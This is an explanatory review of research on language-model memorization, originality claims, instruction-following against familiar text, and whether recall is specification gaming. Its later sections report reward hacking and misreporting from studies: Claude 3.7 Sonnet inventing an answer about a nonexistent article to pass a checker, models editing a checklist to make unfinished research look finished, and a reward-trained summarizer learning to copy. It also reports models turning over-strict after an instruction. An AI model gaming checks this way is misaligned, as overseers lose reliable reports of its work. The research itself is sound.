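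It is much harder to tell whether the model recalled these solutions. Aletheia's logs show that it never opened the 1981 paper, but a sequel by some of the same authors appears in them many times. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces knowledge from its training without credit. Logs can't show which papers an agent's weights already contained. But problem 397 has a short solution that a strong model could plausibly find without having seen it. If a solution was published earlier, the model can't be credited with a new result, but that doesn't prove it recalled the solution.

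A public wiki tracks AI work on these problems, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts its entries up to the end of June 2026. AI systems had produced results on 57 problems with little human help, and no one had found comparable literature. For another 24, people found comparable literature afterward. So roughly 30% of the results that might at first have looked new had comparable literature, and that share can only grow as people find more.

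#### New results with old methods

A result can be new even if the method isn't. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum member known for tracing earlier solutions searched for one to this problem and found none. But Kevin Barreto, who was involved in that work, says the argument closely follows earlier human ones. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques.

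Even when a theorem is new, its proof may use arguments from earlier work that should be cited. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a test on recent research problems, all three referees of one AI proof asked for revisions because similar arguments already existed and the proof didn't cite them. They otherwise thought it was well written.

Problem 1196 is a better candidate for a new method. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that people who had tried it before began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT solved it in its original form, with a strategy that surprised specialists.

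#### Results that recall can't explain

For obscure problems, failing to find an earlier solution is weak evidence that none exists. For famous ones it is very strong evidence, because a correct solution would have been major news. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, lists several that AI helped to settle in 2026:

- In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, which uses tools from a distant field, algebraic number theory.
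- In July, L. Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain polynomial maps always have an inverse. The counterexample is a single explicit map, so anyone who had published it earlier would have settled the question at once.
- In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

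A model can't have recalled a proof or counterexample that didn't exist when it was trained. These results refute the idea that language models only return what they have stored. They don't show that any particular answer is new, because the same kinds of system also produced the solutions to problems 397 and 333.

A new proof can also contain someone else's ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI released computer-checked solutions to ten open problems, and researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their unpublished work. A literature search can't settle whether they did, because it only covers published work.

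### How to check an idea

These cases suggest the following procedure for a research proposal or proof. Most of it also works for a plot.

1. **Search before calling the idea new.** Write it out in plain terms, without the names the model has invented. List the problem, each step of the method and the claimed result separately, and search for each in the vocabulary of several fields. Include blogs, theses and contest archives. For a story, list the events without the names or setting.
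2. **Ask reviewers to find a source, not to rate novelty.** Give them a scale like the one above and ask them to show which part of the source matches which part of the idea. Mix in comparable human work without saying which is which, so that the human rate can serve as a baseline.
3. **Show the closest match to its author.** In the plagiarism study, authors lowered a third of the high scores they replied about. They may also know of unpublished or older work that a search would miss.
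4. **Test for recall separately.** Repeat the request with no search tool and no papers in the prompt. Then, as a negative control, count close matches with work that appeared after the model's training ended. If these are as common as matches with earlier work, after allowing for how much of each the reviewers searched, coincidence is a better explanation than memory.
5. **Say exactly what is new.** Report the result and the method separately. If nobody found a source, say who looked and where.

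## Whether models obey when told to depart from known text

The obvious way to stop a model from reciting memorized text when someone wants new writing is to tell it not to. Researchers have tested this by forbidding copying, by asking for an answer that differs from the familiar one, and by adding requirements until no memorized text should meet them all. A model may fail such a test because it recalled something or because the task was too difficult, so the results can be hard to interpret.

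### Forbidding copies

Aerni and colleagues repeated part of their 2024 study with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. They used it to tell the models to write text so original that a web search for a few words of it would find nothing. To save money, they used only the 11 smaller tasks, with 220 prompts in total.

The Llama 3.1 models' average overlap rate fell from about 16% to about 6%, and the GPT and Claude models' rates fell by at least three percentage points. But the models still sometimes reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters, or roughly 100 words.

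The researchers also tried a general system prompt that didn't ask for originality, adapted from one Anthropic used for Claude. It lowered the average slightly too, so part of the improvement may come from having any system prompt. But strings longer than about 100 characters remained as common as before, whereas the instruction to be original shortened the longest copies.

The average overlap with known text can fall sharply without any change in the worst cases. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers of 2,000 characters each, and stock phrases make up 15% of every answer. One answer also contains a copied passage of 700 characters. If an instruction gets the model to reword two-thirds of the stock phrases, the average drops by ten percentage points. Removing the copied passage would lower it by only 0.035 points. A publisher worried about plagiarism cares mainly about that passage, so a test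 should report the longest match and the share of answers with a match of at least 50 tokens, as well as the average.

A leftover stock phrase is also weak evidence of disobedience, because a model without a search tool can't check which phrases are already online. A long copied passage is much stronger evidence. Neither the average overlap rate nor the longest match measures the quality of the answers. For example, an Nginx tutorial with invented option names would have a very low overlap rate, but its instructions wouldn't work.

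Instructing a model to depart from known text takes much less work than training it to prefer original text, and the instruction seems worth including. But it isn't enough for anyone who has to rule out long copied passages.

### Asking for an unfamiliar ending

Another approach is to ask for a famous saying with the wrong ending. In one item, the model has to write a quote that ends in "heavy", given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The testers compare the probabilities the model gives to "heavy" and to the usual ending, "fonder". The item counts as correct if "heavy" is more probable, so random guessing would score 50%.

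The item comes from Memo Trap, a set of 936 items that won an award in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy fell steadily with scale in most families of models. Two families improved slightly at their largest size, but both had started above 50% and finished below it. GPT-4 also scored below 50%, lower than every GPT-3 model. Human contractors who answered a sample of the items gave the intended answer every time.

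McKenzie and colleagues' explanation is that a model draws on both its training and its prompt, and that larger models rely more on their training when the two conflict. The results of another winning task fit this explanation. Models had to repeat sentences exactly, including mistakes such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually did so, while larger ones more often corrected the spelling. The trend was stronger in two model families with extra training on human feedback, which is surprising because that training should make models better at following instructions.

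Memo Trap has a flaw that may exaggerate the problem. A model might favor "fonder" as the start of a longer ending that obeys the instruction, such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy". Making clear that the sentence stops after the chosen word could have prevented this.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on the prize's tasks. More reasoning rarely made the models less accurate on these tasks, which is mildly reassuring. But the study varied the amount of reasoning rather than the size of the model, so it didn't test whether the 2023 trend still holds. The best evidence for models from 2026 comes from riddles.

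### Changing a famous puzzle

A cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The traditional answer is that Friday is the horse's name. If the cowboy leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 such pairs and put each riddle to nine models ten times. They also gave a few riddles each to 100 people. To measure memorization, they gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. These are the results for six of the models:

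| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
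| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

The models did much worse on the altered riddles, and people did much better. In about 91% of their mistakes on these, the models answered as if the removed trick were still there. Models that could recite a riddle better were more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version.

A model that has memorized a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and solved 86% of the altered ones.

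The test is limited because all nine models answered without extended reasoning, which many people now use, and because the prompt included no instruction to ignore the familiar riddle. The question "How is that possible?" also suggests a trick, so it is somewhat reasonable for a model to look for one. The results show that recall can override the details of a question, which is slightly different from overriding an instruction.

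#### Telling the model to take the question literally

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, did add an instruction. Their test, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of short Chinese text problems, each pair an original and an altered version. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions and never meet, but OpenAI's o1 still got it wrong.

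Scores averaged 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. o1's score fell from 86% to 30%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 86% to 23%. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen originals that leading models could already solve. But this selection is unlikely to explain most of the drop, since the altered problems are also at about an elementary school level.

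The models might have assumed that the changed word was a typing error. To test this, the researchers told them that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26%, so the typing-error explanation accounts for only a small part of the failure. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. Some models became too strict, for example refusing to decide whether a game was fair without a definition of "fair".

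Problems with no solution were the hardest. GPT-4.5 recognized only 13% of them, but 58% when given both the instruction and an example of another unsolvable problem. DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11% with the same help. GPT-4.5's improvement suggests that it could recognize more unsolvable problems than it normally did, but the example may simply have encouraged it to answer "no solution". The same prompt would have to be tested on solvable problems to find out.

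#### When the model notices the change

A model that overlooks the altered word has made a different mistake from one that notices it and gives the old answer anyway. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, separated the two by having a language model read the opening paragraphs of each answer and judge whether they reflected the changed condition. They then calculated

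$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\text{attempts that reflected the change and were correct}}{\text{attempts that reflected the change}}$$

On 80 altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 74% by this measure with its reasoning mode off and 38% with it on. With reasoning on, 96% of its attempts reflected the change, so misreading the puzzle does not explain the failures. In one puzzle about breeding rabbits, the rabbits were permanently infertile, and the correct answer was that their number stayed the same. A reasoning model interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and calculated the Fibonacci sequence.

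Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did worse with reasoning, falling from 80% to 66%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 70% with or without it. The puzzles cover only ten basic ideas, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other puzzles. The same study also altered competition mathematics problems, but low scores there are harder to interpret, since a model can read the new condition correctly and still fail because the new problem is difficult.

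#### Instructions that go against habit

Models sometimes fail to depart from the familiar even when no particular stored text is involved. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on 1,012 instructions, half in Chinese and half in English, that conflict with what they learn from example answers. The instructions ask for things such as code without comments, deliberately wrong answers, and advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks. On the English half, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, GPT-5 73.7% and DeepSeek-V3.1 34.4%.

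DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero when asked for deliberately wrong answers but 72% when asked for code without comments. A single overall score is therefore a poor guide to which habit a model can't break. If a model asked for an unusual story keeps ending with a tidy moral, the cause may well be such a habit rather than a memorized story.

Reasoning helped on this test. Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% in its reasoning version and 40.3% in its ordinary one, although the same family did worse with reasoning on Jang and colleagues' puzzles. Perhaps extra reasoning helps a model check its answer against a plain instruction, but in a puzzle also gives it more chances to return to the famous version. Gema and colleagues found something similar when they disguised trivial counting questions as well-known paradoxes. OpenAI's o3 did better when they added more irrelevant material, possibly because the paradox became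 harder to recognize. These mixed results are a reason to test current models with reasoning both on and off.

### Adding constraints until no stored story fits

A model asked for a story about a dragon could retell any dragon story it has memorized. If the story must also involve love and the sea, fewer of them will fit. Suppose a model has memorized a million stories and each new requirement rules out half of those that remain. About 7,800 stories would satisfy 7 requirements, about 30 would satisfy 15, and probably none would satisfy 23. Real requirements aren't independent, but the number of suitable stories should still fall quickly.

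Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test story writing in *CS4*. They had GPT-4 write 39 constraints for each of 100 story prompts, then made versions with 7, 15, 23, 31 and 39 constraints, each including all the constraints from the shorter lists. GPT-4 also wrote a basic story for each prompt without seeing the constraints. The model under test had to revise that story to satisfy the given constraints in about 500 words.

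GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, decided what share of the constraints each story met and rated its coherence. Multiplying the two gives a quality score between 0 and 1. Atmakuru and colleagues treat a smaller fall in this score as a sign of greater creativity, because a model that depends on stored stories should suffer most when they stop fitting. For constraints taken from existing stories, the scores were:

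| Model (each with about 7 billion weights) | 7 constraints | 39 constraints | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo Instruct | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Mistral | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Gemma | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| OLMo SFT | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| OLMo Base | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

When the number of constraints rose from 7 to 23, Llama 2's stories stayed about as coherent but met 25% fewer of the constraints. From 7 to 39 constraints, the share met fell by about 35% for Llama 2 and about 20% for Gemma. A test that measured only coherence would have missed much of this decline.

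OLMo SFT is instruction-tuned, and OLMo Instruct is also trained on human preferences. This extra training added 0.16 points with 7 constraints but only 0.04 with 39. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that it teaches a model to choose better stories from its training data, which no longer helps when no stored story fits the constraints.

#### The problem of difficulty

The results would look much the same if no model had memorized anything, because extra constraints make writing harder for anyone. Fitting 39 of them into 500 words leaves about 13 words for each. Atmakuru and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they had no human writers for comparison. If small models can keep track of only so much, that would also bring the two OLMo models' scores together. The size of the fall can also mislead. OLMo Base has the second-smallest fall in the table, but it also wrote the worst stories,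 so it had less room to fall.

The design has two further weaknesses as a test of recall. Half of the prompts used constraints that GPT-4 had extracted from a story on Reddit, so at least one existing story meets all 39. The researchers knew that a model might have memorized that story, and partly for that reason they supplied a different one, written by GPT-4, for the model to revise. But a model can then do well with 7 constraints by making a few edits to the supplied story, without recalling anything. CS4 is a reasonable test of writing under many constraints, but it gives little direct evidence about memorized stories.

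Because OLMo's training data is public, researchers could test this more directly. They could ask for stories without supplying a draft, vary the number of constraints, and search the training data for long matches to each story. If the model had been relying on memorized text, the matches should become rarer as the constraints increase.

### Telling inability from disregard

When a model fails on an altered version of a famous item, the better way to identify the cause is to compare that version with a control item that asks for the same thing and is equally difficult but has no famous version. Comparing it with the original isn't enough, because the alteration may change the difficulty.

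For the Memo Trap item, a control could ask for a sentence that ends in "heavy" and begins "Distance makes the voice grow". The grammar, the instruction and the required word are the same, and "heavy" is still an odd ending, but no proverb competes with it. With a set of such pairs, the effect of recall is

$$\text{recall effect} = \text{success rate on controls} - \text{success rate on famous items}$$

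If a model succeeds on 95% of the controls and 60% of the famous items, it can follow this kind of instruction, and the 35-point gap is probably due to recall. If it succeeds on 60% of both, it has trouble with the instruction itself.

| Control items | Famous items | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | Mostly wrong | The model can do the task, but the stored text overrides the instruction |
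| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | The task is too hard, so the test can't detect an effect of recall |
| Mostly correct | Mostly correct | The model follows the instruction despite any stored text |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly correct | The controls are harder than intended |

The comparison depends on the two sets being equally difficult. For the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues found that the altered versions were not harder for people, but a question that is easy for a person can be hard for a model. A useful extra check is to run both sets on a model that can't recite the famous texts. If the sets are equally difficult, it should do about equally well on each.

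Each item also needs several attempts. A model that gives the right answer to an open question in three attempts out of ten probably has the ability, even if its usual answer is the famous one. This doesn't work for two-option items, because a guess is right half the time.

For stories, researchers could take 39 constraints from a widely reprinted story and 39 from an unpublished one of similar length and style, then ask a model for one new story per set. Both sets can be satisfied, since each comes from an existing story. If the model does much better with the first set, recall is probably helping, and a search for long matches with the reprinted story would show whether the model copied its wording.

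Aerni and colleagues' news articles about events after the models' training could again serve as the control when testing an instruction not to copy. If the instruction suppresses memorized reports, overlap should fall more for articles about earlier events than for articles about later ones. If it falls equally for both, the model has probably just reworded its stock phrases.

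## Deciding whether recall is specification gaming

A model may recite an old poem even when it is able to write a new one. Perhaps the request simply triggers a poem it has strongly memorized. Or perhaps recited poems earned high reward in training, in which case the behavior may be specification gaming. The difference affects the remedy, because a model that learned to recite from its reward will probably learn it again unless someone changes the reward.

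### Two conditions

In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind defined specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a definition that is easier to apply. An action counts as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function, such as a training reward, a benchmark or a filter.

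In one test, a model has to complete several small tasks and save the answers, but the file that should contain one of the tasks is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format. A model games this test if it makes up an answer that passes and doesn't mention that the file was empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so by summarizing an article that didn't exist.

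Neither condition requires the model to aim for a high score or recognize that it is doing anything wrong. This makes the definition usable for recall, since a model often can't tell whether a sentence it has written was in its training data.

Some researchers use "reward hacking" for any gaming of an evaluation, and others only for gaming during reinforcement learning. In training, a high score changes the weights and makes the behavior more common. At deployment the weights stay fixed, but a model can still find ways to score well. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models a task they could pass only by editing a checklist to make unfinished research look finished. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When the researchers showed it its low score and let it reflect and try again, it did so in 2% of trials. With the same feedback,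 stronger models did so in up to 97% of trials.

### Four cases

| Case | Unintended? | High score? | Specification gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model continues a famous novel word for word | No | Yes, its training loss is very low | No |
| A chat model asked for an original poem returns an old one, and nobody checks | Yes | No, there was no evaluation | No |
| A research system's proposal uses a borrowed method and passes the novelty filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
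| A writing model recites because the judge used in its training gave recited prose high scores | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone shows that this happened |

The base model does what it was trained to do when it recites memorized text. Its developers may not have wanted it to store whole novels, but that isn't enough to make recitation specification gaming. If it were, nearly all unwanted memorization would count as gaming, and the term would no longer help anyone choose a remedy.

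The recited poem is clearly not what the user wanted, but it hasn't received a score. It could receive one if the user clicks a "thumbs up" button and the developer trains on the click. Earlier training may also have rewarded recited poems and led the model to produce this one. An investigator couldn't tell from the output alone and would need to know how the developer trained the model.

The research proposal meets both conditions, as did the plagiarized proposals in Gupta and Pruthi's study, so the label "specification gaming" fits. But the fault in that study was mostly in the novelty filter. It rejected hardly any proposals, so borrowing a method gave a proposal almost no advantage, and there is no evidence that the model had learned to get past it.

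A worse evaluator would give an idea a higher score for hiding its source. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) warns that a judge that reads only the final text can do this, and can also penalize an idea for citing earlier work. If a system showed the model such a judge's scores and let it revise, the easiest way to raise the score might be to delete a citation. The paper's solution gives the judge a record of whether anyone checked each claim and against what evidence.

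Specification gaming is hardest to establish for the writing model. Someone would have to show that the judge gives recited prose high scores and that training on those scores makes the model recite more. Nobody seems to have published a study that shows both for text recalled from a model's weights.

A passage by a professional novelist may be better than anything the model can write, so a judge that scores only quality would rate it highly even without a bias toward memorized text. Giving that passage in response to a request for new writing would still be specification gaming.

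### Evidence that judges reward copying

#### Summaries copied from the prompt

The closest direct evidence concerns text copied from the prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to write summaries. They had people pick the best of four summaries, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to score well on the reward model.

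After 60,000 such comparisons, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarizing news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% of the time for news.

Ziegler and colleagues had told the labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. In samples of 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. Another version, which had first learned from human-written summaries, copied far less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. The researchers also suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. They acknowledged that the labelers had not been judging the kind of quality the model was meant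 to learn.

This shows that reinforcement learning on human preferences can teach a model to copy. Recalled text might sometimes have the same advantage. *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (2023) found that, for several models, memorized text was associated with far fewer factual errors. It also found that the models that memorized the most usually wrote better. But larger models tend to both memorize more and write better, so the second result doesn't show that a judge would prefer a recited passage.

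#### A taste for familiar text

People may also like text because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. They modeled the reward $R$ for an answer as

$$R = U + \alpha \log P + \text{noise}$$

where $U$ is the answer's real usefulness and $P$ is the probability a base model gives it. A positive $\alpha$ means that raters favor text the base model finds likely. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

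Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. Zhang and colleagues show that if several answers are equally useful, the best policy under this reward gives each of them a new probability, $P_{\text{new}}$, where

$$P_{\text{new}} \propto P^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

Suppose a base model recites one memorized poem 10% of the time and otherwise writes one of 90 equally good poems, each 1% of the time. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and the memorized poem's share rises to about 53%, so a fairly mild preference for familiar text could make recitation the usual answer.

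That is only a prediction, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test memorized passages. Their estimates of $\alpha$ use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so the estimates can't be used in it directly. Even among equally correct answers, raters may have preferred some of the more predictable ones because they were more clearly written.

#### Judges that ignore the instruction

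Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, come closer to testing memorized text. They showed judges pairs of answers in which one followed the instruction and the other did not but was more familiar, such as an idiom in its usual form. They call a preference for the familiar answer "familiar knowledge bias". They showed each of the 12 pairs in both orders, so a judge that guessed would get about 12 of 24 right.

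| Judge | Type | Correct out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General model | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 | General model | 11 |
| AutoJ-13B | Model trained to judge | 5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Reward model | 22 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Reward model | 12 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Reward model | 8 |

Some judges clearly can prefer a well-known text to one that does what the user asked, but the best judges of 2024 rarely did. The researchers also picked or wrote the examples to expose this bias, and the familiar answers were short sayings and common facts rather than long passages.

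#### Evidence against

If training taught judges to prefer predictable writing, the preference should grow from one training stage to the next. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested for this increase in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, using two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The model from each stage wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

After training, the models' own stories were more predictable. Measured by a model from the other family, they were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less surprising for Zephyr. The models' judgments of which story was better hardly changed. By the best estimates, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story in a pair grew by as much as one percentage point. The upper limit was about five points, for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

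This is moderately strong evidence that training small judges doesn't increase their preference for predictable prose. But it doesn't rule out a preference that already exists after pretraining, and the untrained OLMo-2 judge slightly favored predictable stories. The researchers also didn't select any stories for being memorized.

Other studies have found biases toward familiar styles. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the base model they were built on. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that rewards correlate with how likely a text is under particular language models, especially models that supplied much of the public preference data. A reward model built on the same base as the model that wrote the text would presumably have memorized many of the same passages, but neither study tested whether this raises those passages' scores.

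#### Rare errors in the reward

Recited passages are probably rare in the data used to train reward models, but they could still matter because reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a small error. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on a million Sudoku grids, 500 of which were invalid but labeled valid. Those 500 were the only grids that ended in 7. The reward model was 99.3% accurate on test data, but when the researchers trained a generator on its scores, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid.

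Raters who can't recognize a recited passage may make a similarly consistent mistake. The Sudoku error was unusually easy to exploit, though, because one digit identified every mislabeled grid, and recited prose has no such simple marker.

### When recall rises without a reward for it

Even if a model recites more after reinforcement learning, the reward may not be the reason. Researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, did better on the MATH-500 benchmark after training with random rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, concluded that the training had mainly helped it recall answers it already knew. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed no problems word for word on a newer benchmark, and random rewards brought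 no reliable improvement on freshly generated arithmetic problems.

Their explanation involves a limit on how far one update can move a token's probability, which in their example is 20% of its starting value in either direction. The algorithm pushes the probability back up if it falls below this range and back down if it rises above it. For a token at 50%, the range is 40% to 60%, and random changes roughly cancel out. For a token at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push ever happens. Tokens in memorized answers usually start with high probabilities, so they tend to become even more likely.

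*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the recall to particular middle layers of Qwen and showed that adjusting neurons there could strengthen or weaken it. The paper found no such mechanism in Llama or OLMo models. Some of Qwen's improvement also came from learning the expected answer format.

If a benchmark is supposed to measure reasoning, recall that raises its score meets both conditions for gaming. But a mathematics problem is not a request for new text, and the random rewards here did not favor recall. A study of writing models would therefore need a group trained with random rewards. Without one, researchers might mistake an effect of the training algorithm for an effect of the judge.

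### An experiment that would decide the question

The main difficulty is separating memorization from quality, since famous passages are often famous because they are good. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability, but could not do it reliably. In the pairs they read without knowing which was which, three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. A judge that preferred the more predictable stories might have preferred them for their coherence.

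Random assignment would solve this:

1. Collect several hundred unpublished stories and divide them at random into two halves. Train two otherwise identical models, inserting one half many times into the first model's data and the other half into the second's. Then check that each model can recite its own half.
2. Build a reward model from each, using the same human preference data. Every story is now memorized by one reward model and new to the other. If stories score higher with the reward model that has memorized them, quality can't be the reason.
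3. Train each writing model in three ways: with an ordinary judge, with the same judge but no reward for answers that contain long matches with the inserted stories, and with random rewards.
4. Ask for new stories on subjects that did not come up in training, without quoting any of the inserted text. Count the answers that contain a match of at least 50 tokens with the inserted half. The other half serves as a negative control.

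If recitation rises with the ordinary judge but not in the other two groups, the model learned it from the reward, and the behavior is reward hacking. If it also rises with random rewards, the algorithm is at least part of the cause. If it doesn't rise in any group, the model did not learn to recite from this judge. If recitation does rise with the ordinary judge, the scores from step 2 would help explain why. If the judge scores memorized and new stories equally, the recited stories were probably rewarded for their quality, and the developer would need to penalize copying rather than correct a bias toward familiar text.

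Human raters wouldn't recognize the unpublished stories either, so this experiment wouldn't test whether *people* reward famous text. Testing that would require a separate comparison of raters who recognize a passage with raters who don't.

The wording of the question given to the judge also matters. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which text was "more creative", one trained judge chose a scrambled version of a story's words over the intact story 87% of the time. When they asked which was "better", it usually chose the intact story. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) notes that AI ratings of originality diverge from experts' ratings. Even a sensible judge therefore shouldn't be used to measure originality, and searching the training data is more reliable.

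### Other names for the same behavior

Specification gaming is not the only possible description of unwanted recall.

In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues described *shortcut learning*, in which a model learns a rule that works on standard tests but fails when conditions change. This fits the altered riddles well, since recalling the famous answer works until someone changes the question. Yan and colleagues also use "shortcut" for recalling a mathematical answer instead of working it out. A shortcut can also be gaming if it raises a score in a way nobody intended. "Shortcut" fits a recited story less well, because a request for a story has no single correct answer to reach by a quicker route.

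In *goal misgeneralization*, the training reward is right in every case, but the model learns a goal that leads to different behavior in new situations. Suppose a developer rewards well-known text only when people ask for it, as with software licenses and quotations. The model might learn to produce the best-known text on any subject, even when someone asks for a new poem. Since the rewards were already correct, the developer would have to add requests for new writing to the training instead of changing the rewards. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because a model that recites from habit would behave much the same as one with a mistaken goal.

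Or the model may be unable to do what the user asked. Control items that are equally difficult but have no famous version can test for this. But inability doesn't rule out gaming. Copying earned the summarization model such a high reward partly because it couldn't paraphrase accurately. A model that wrote better might have gained less from copying, even with the same labelers.

### What differences between training stages suggest

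Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming was 32% to 170% more common afterward. In contrast, later training seems to have made some models copy less. Instruction tuning suppressed most of Llama 3.1 405B's copying, and the tuned version of OLMo-7B wrote more novel text than the base version.

Together, these results weakly suggest that most everyday copying is left over from pretraining, and that models did not learn it by gaming a reward. If it were mainly gaming, one might expect later training to increase it. None of these studies draws this conclusion, and there are several reasons to be cautious about it:

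- The two sets of results involve different models and different kinds of training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly rewards correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, while instruction tuning imitates example answers.
- None of the eight gaming tests measured copying. Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding tests but only 43% in the others, which are more like requests for prose.
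- Some of the earlier models weren't capable enough to game the harder tests, so part of the increase may reflect ability rather than inclination.
- The smallest increase was in a pair of OLMo 3 models. The first had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models, and the second also had preference training.

Code could be an exception, because a reward based on whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on where the code came from. In the whole-program tests, several newer Claude models copied far more than Claude Opus 4.6 did, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had rewarded recalled code. But copying did not reliably make those programs work, so it did not clearly earn a higher score at deployment. Anthropic could check its training records to see whether recalled code scored better during training.

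## Preventing copies while the text is generated

Someone who runs a language model can reduce copying without retraining the model, by changing how it picks each token or by checking the text before a user sees it. Methods that add no computation have little effect, and the strongest ones require a second model. Most of these methods come from research on copyright and aim to avoid the wording of particular works, which is a narrower goal than giving a user something new.

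### Sampling settings

The temperature setting controls how random a model's choices are. If the model gives a token the probability $P$, at temperature $T$ the decoding procedure samples it in proportion to $P^{1/T}$. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens. At 0, the procedure always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

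Suppose a model gives each token of a memorized 50-token passage a probability of 0.99 and one alternative the remaining 0.01. At a temperature of 1, it completes the passage about 60% of the time. At 0.5, this rises to 99.5%. At 1.5, it falls to about 10%, but a temperature that high would also make ordinary prose erratic.

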